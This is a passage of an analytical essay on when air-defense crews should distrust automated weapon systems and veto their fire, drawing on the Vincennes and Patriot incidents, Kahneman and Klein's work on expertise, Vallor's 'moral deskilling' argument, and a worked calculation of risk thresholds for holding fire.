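The failures in earlier cases suggest that much of the useful skill is knowing when to distrust the display. Someone on the Vincennes needed to realize that the IFF unit was still set to receive signals from the airport. Someone on the Gettysburg needed to know that the lack of an IFF reply from a track meant little that night. Kahneman and Klein consider noticing that a situation is abnormal to be a mark of real expertise, and the pilots in the 747 simulator had trouble with a similar task.

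Crews can practice spotting faults in the IFF equipment much more often than they can practice the veto itself. For example, a ship may see 20 friendly aircraft a day whose identity it already knows from the schedule. If the equipment displays 98% of their replies when it is working, the chance of three or more missing replies among the 20 is less than 1%. A sailor who counts three should report a possible fault, which technicians can check. That gives the sailor reliable cues, daily practice and fairly quick feedback without firing a weapon.

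Halting a run of fire may be worth practicing separately. After the first mistaken launch, the operator has new evidence, such as a pilot shouting on the radio, and can stop all fire without working out which track is which. But an order to cease fire also prevents shots at real missiles while the order is in force.

Doubting the system is useful only if crews do it selectively. The soldiers of Patriot's Echo battery seem to have been right to hold fire the day after the Navy jet's loss, but if they had held fire at every later alarm, they would have let a real missile through. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely, instead of moving from too much trust to too little.

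A "premortem", a planning method that Kahneman and Klein recommend, could help before a crew turns on automatic mode. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. A watch team might imagine that it has shot down one of its own jets. Someone might mention that the jets are often late, that the IFF was unreliable yesterday, or that the new watch hasn't heard about either problem. The exercise also gives junior sailors a reason to speak up before they have to contradict a captain during an attack.

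Some people might not count all of this as skill at vetoing, because most of it happens minutes or hours before a shot and a different person may do it. But it determines whether the operator at the console has any grounds for doubt when the system is about to fire. If operators do this work themselves, their skill can grow. If engineers and senior officers do all of it, operators may have a veto button but not the skill to judge when to use it.

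### Moral skill and practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that soldiers could also undergo "moral deskilling," a loss of skill in moral judgment. *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) argues that people learn good moral judgment much as they learn other skills, through repeated practice in real situations. Soldiers learn restraint, courage and a sense of when force is justified partly by having to decide whether to use it. If machines make those decisions, soldiers get less practice, and the military may slowly lose people who can make them well.

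The argument is strongest for weapons that attack people, where a soldier may have to decide whether someone is surrendering or whether the danger to bystanders is too great. It is weaker for missile defense. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, can't surrender, and will kill people if it hits. If the operator knows that the track is a missile and that the wreckage will fall into the sea, hardly any moral question remains. But the operator usually doesn't know whether the track is a missile, which is a question of fact.

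Vallor's argument also depends on what soldiers did before automation. A gunner off Okinawa in 1945 had seconds to fire at a diving aircraft and little opportunity to practice moral judgment, so automating that job may have removed very little of that practice. Vallor accepts that technology can also make room for better moral skills. This might happen if a captain uses the time saved to decide where the system may fire.

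But a lieutenant who only watches a system fire may later command a ship and have to decide how much risk of hitting an airliner to accept. Officers who get no early practice with such decisions may later write poor rules. A navy could reduce this problem by having junior officers help set the zones and explain their choices, or by using past shootdowns as exercises. Researchers have not measured moral skill in air defense crews before and after automation, so it is unclear whether this works as well as making real decisions.

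### Accepting risk to spare a stranger

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, one moral choice remains. If a track might be either a missile or an aircraft with people aboard, holding fire protects anyone aboard but puts the ship's crew at greater risk.

Suppose a missile that hits the ship would kill 30 sailors on average, and the ship's remaining defenses would stop nine out of ten missiles. Mistakenly vetoing a shot at a missile would then lead to 3 deaths on average. If the captain counts all lives equally, it is right to spare a possible friendly jet with two people aboard only when the chance that it is friendly is above 60%. For a possible airliner carrying 200 people, a 1.5% chance is enough. If the ship has no other defense left, these thresholds rise to 94% and 13%.

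The captain may have reasons not to count all lives equally. Sailors have accepted some danger as part of their job and airline passengers haven't, which is a reason to accept more risk to the crew to protect the passengers. But a captain has a special duty to the crew, and losing the ship could expose the vessels it was protecting. People can reasonably disagree about these questions, and nobody is likely to settle them in 5 seconds or even 75.

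An officer can settle these questions beforehand, however, and use the seconds to apply the answers. If the rule is that the ship holds fire on anything with even a small chance of being an airliner, the operator only has to judge whether this track has such a chance. The rule also means that a frightened 22-year-old doesn't have to decide alone whose lives matter more.

No rule guarantees that people will follow it under fire. Waiting takes nerve. Will Rogers on the Vincennes and the officers of Alpha battery all had the nerve to delay, but only Alpha's officers used the time to look at the flight data.
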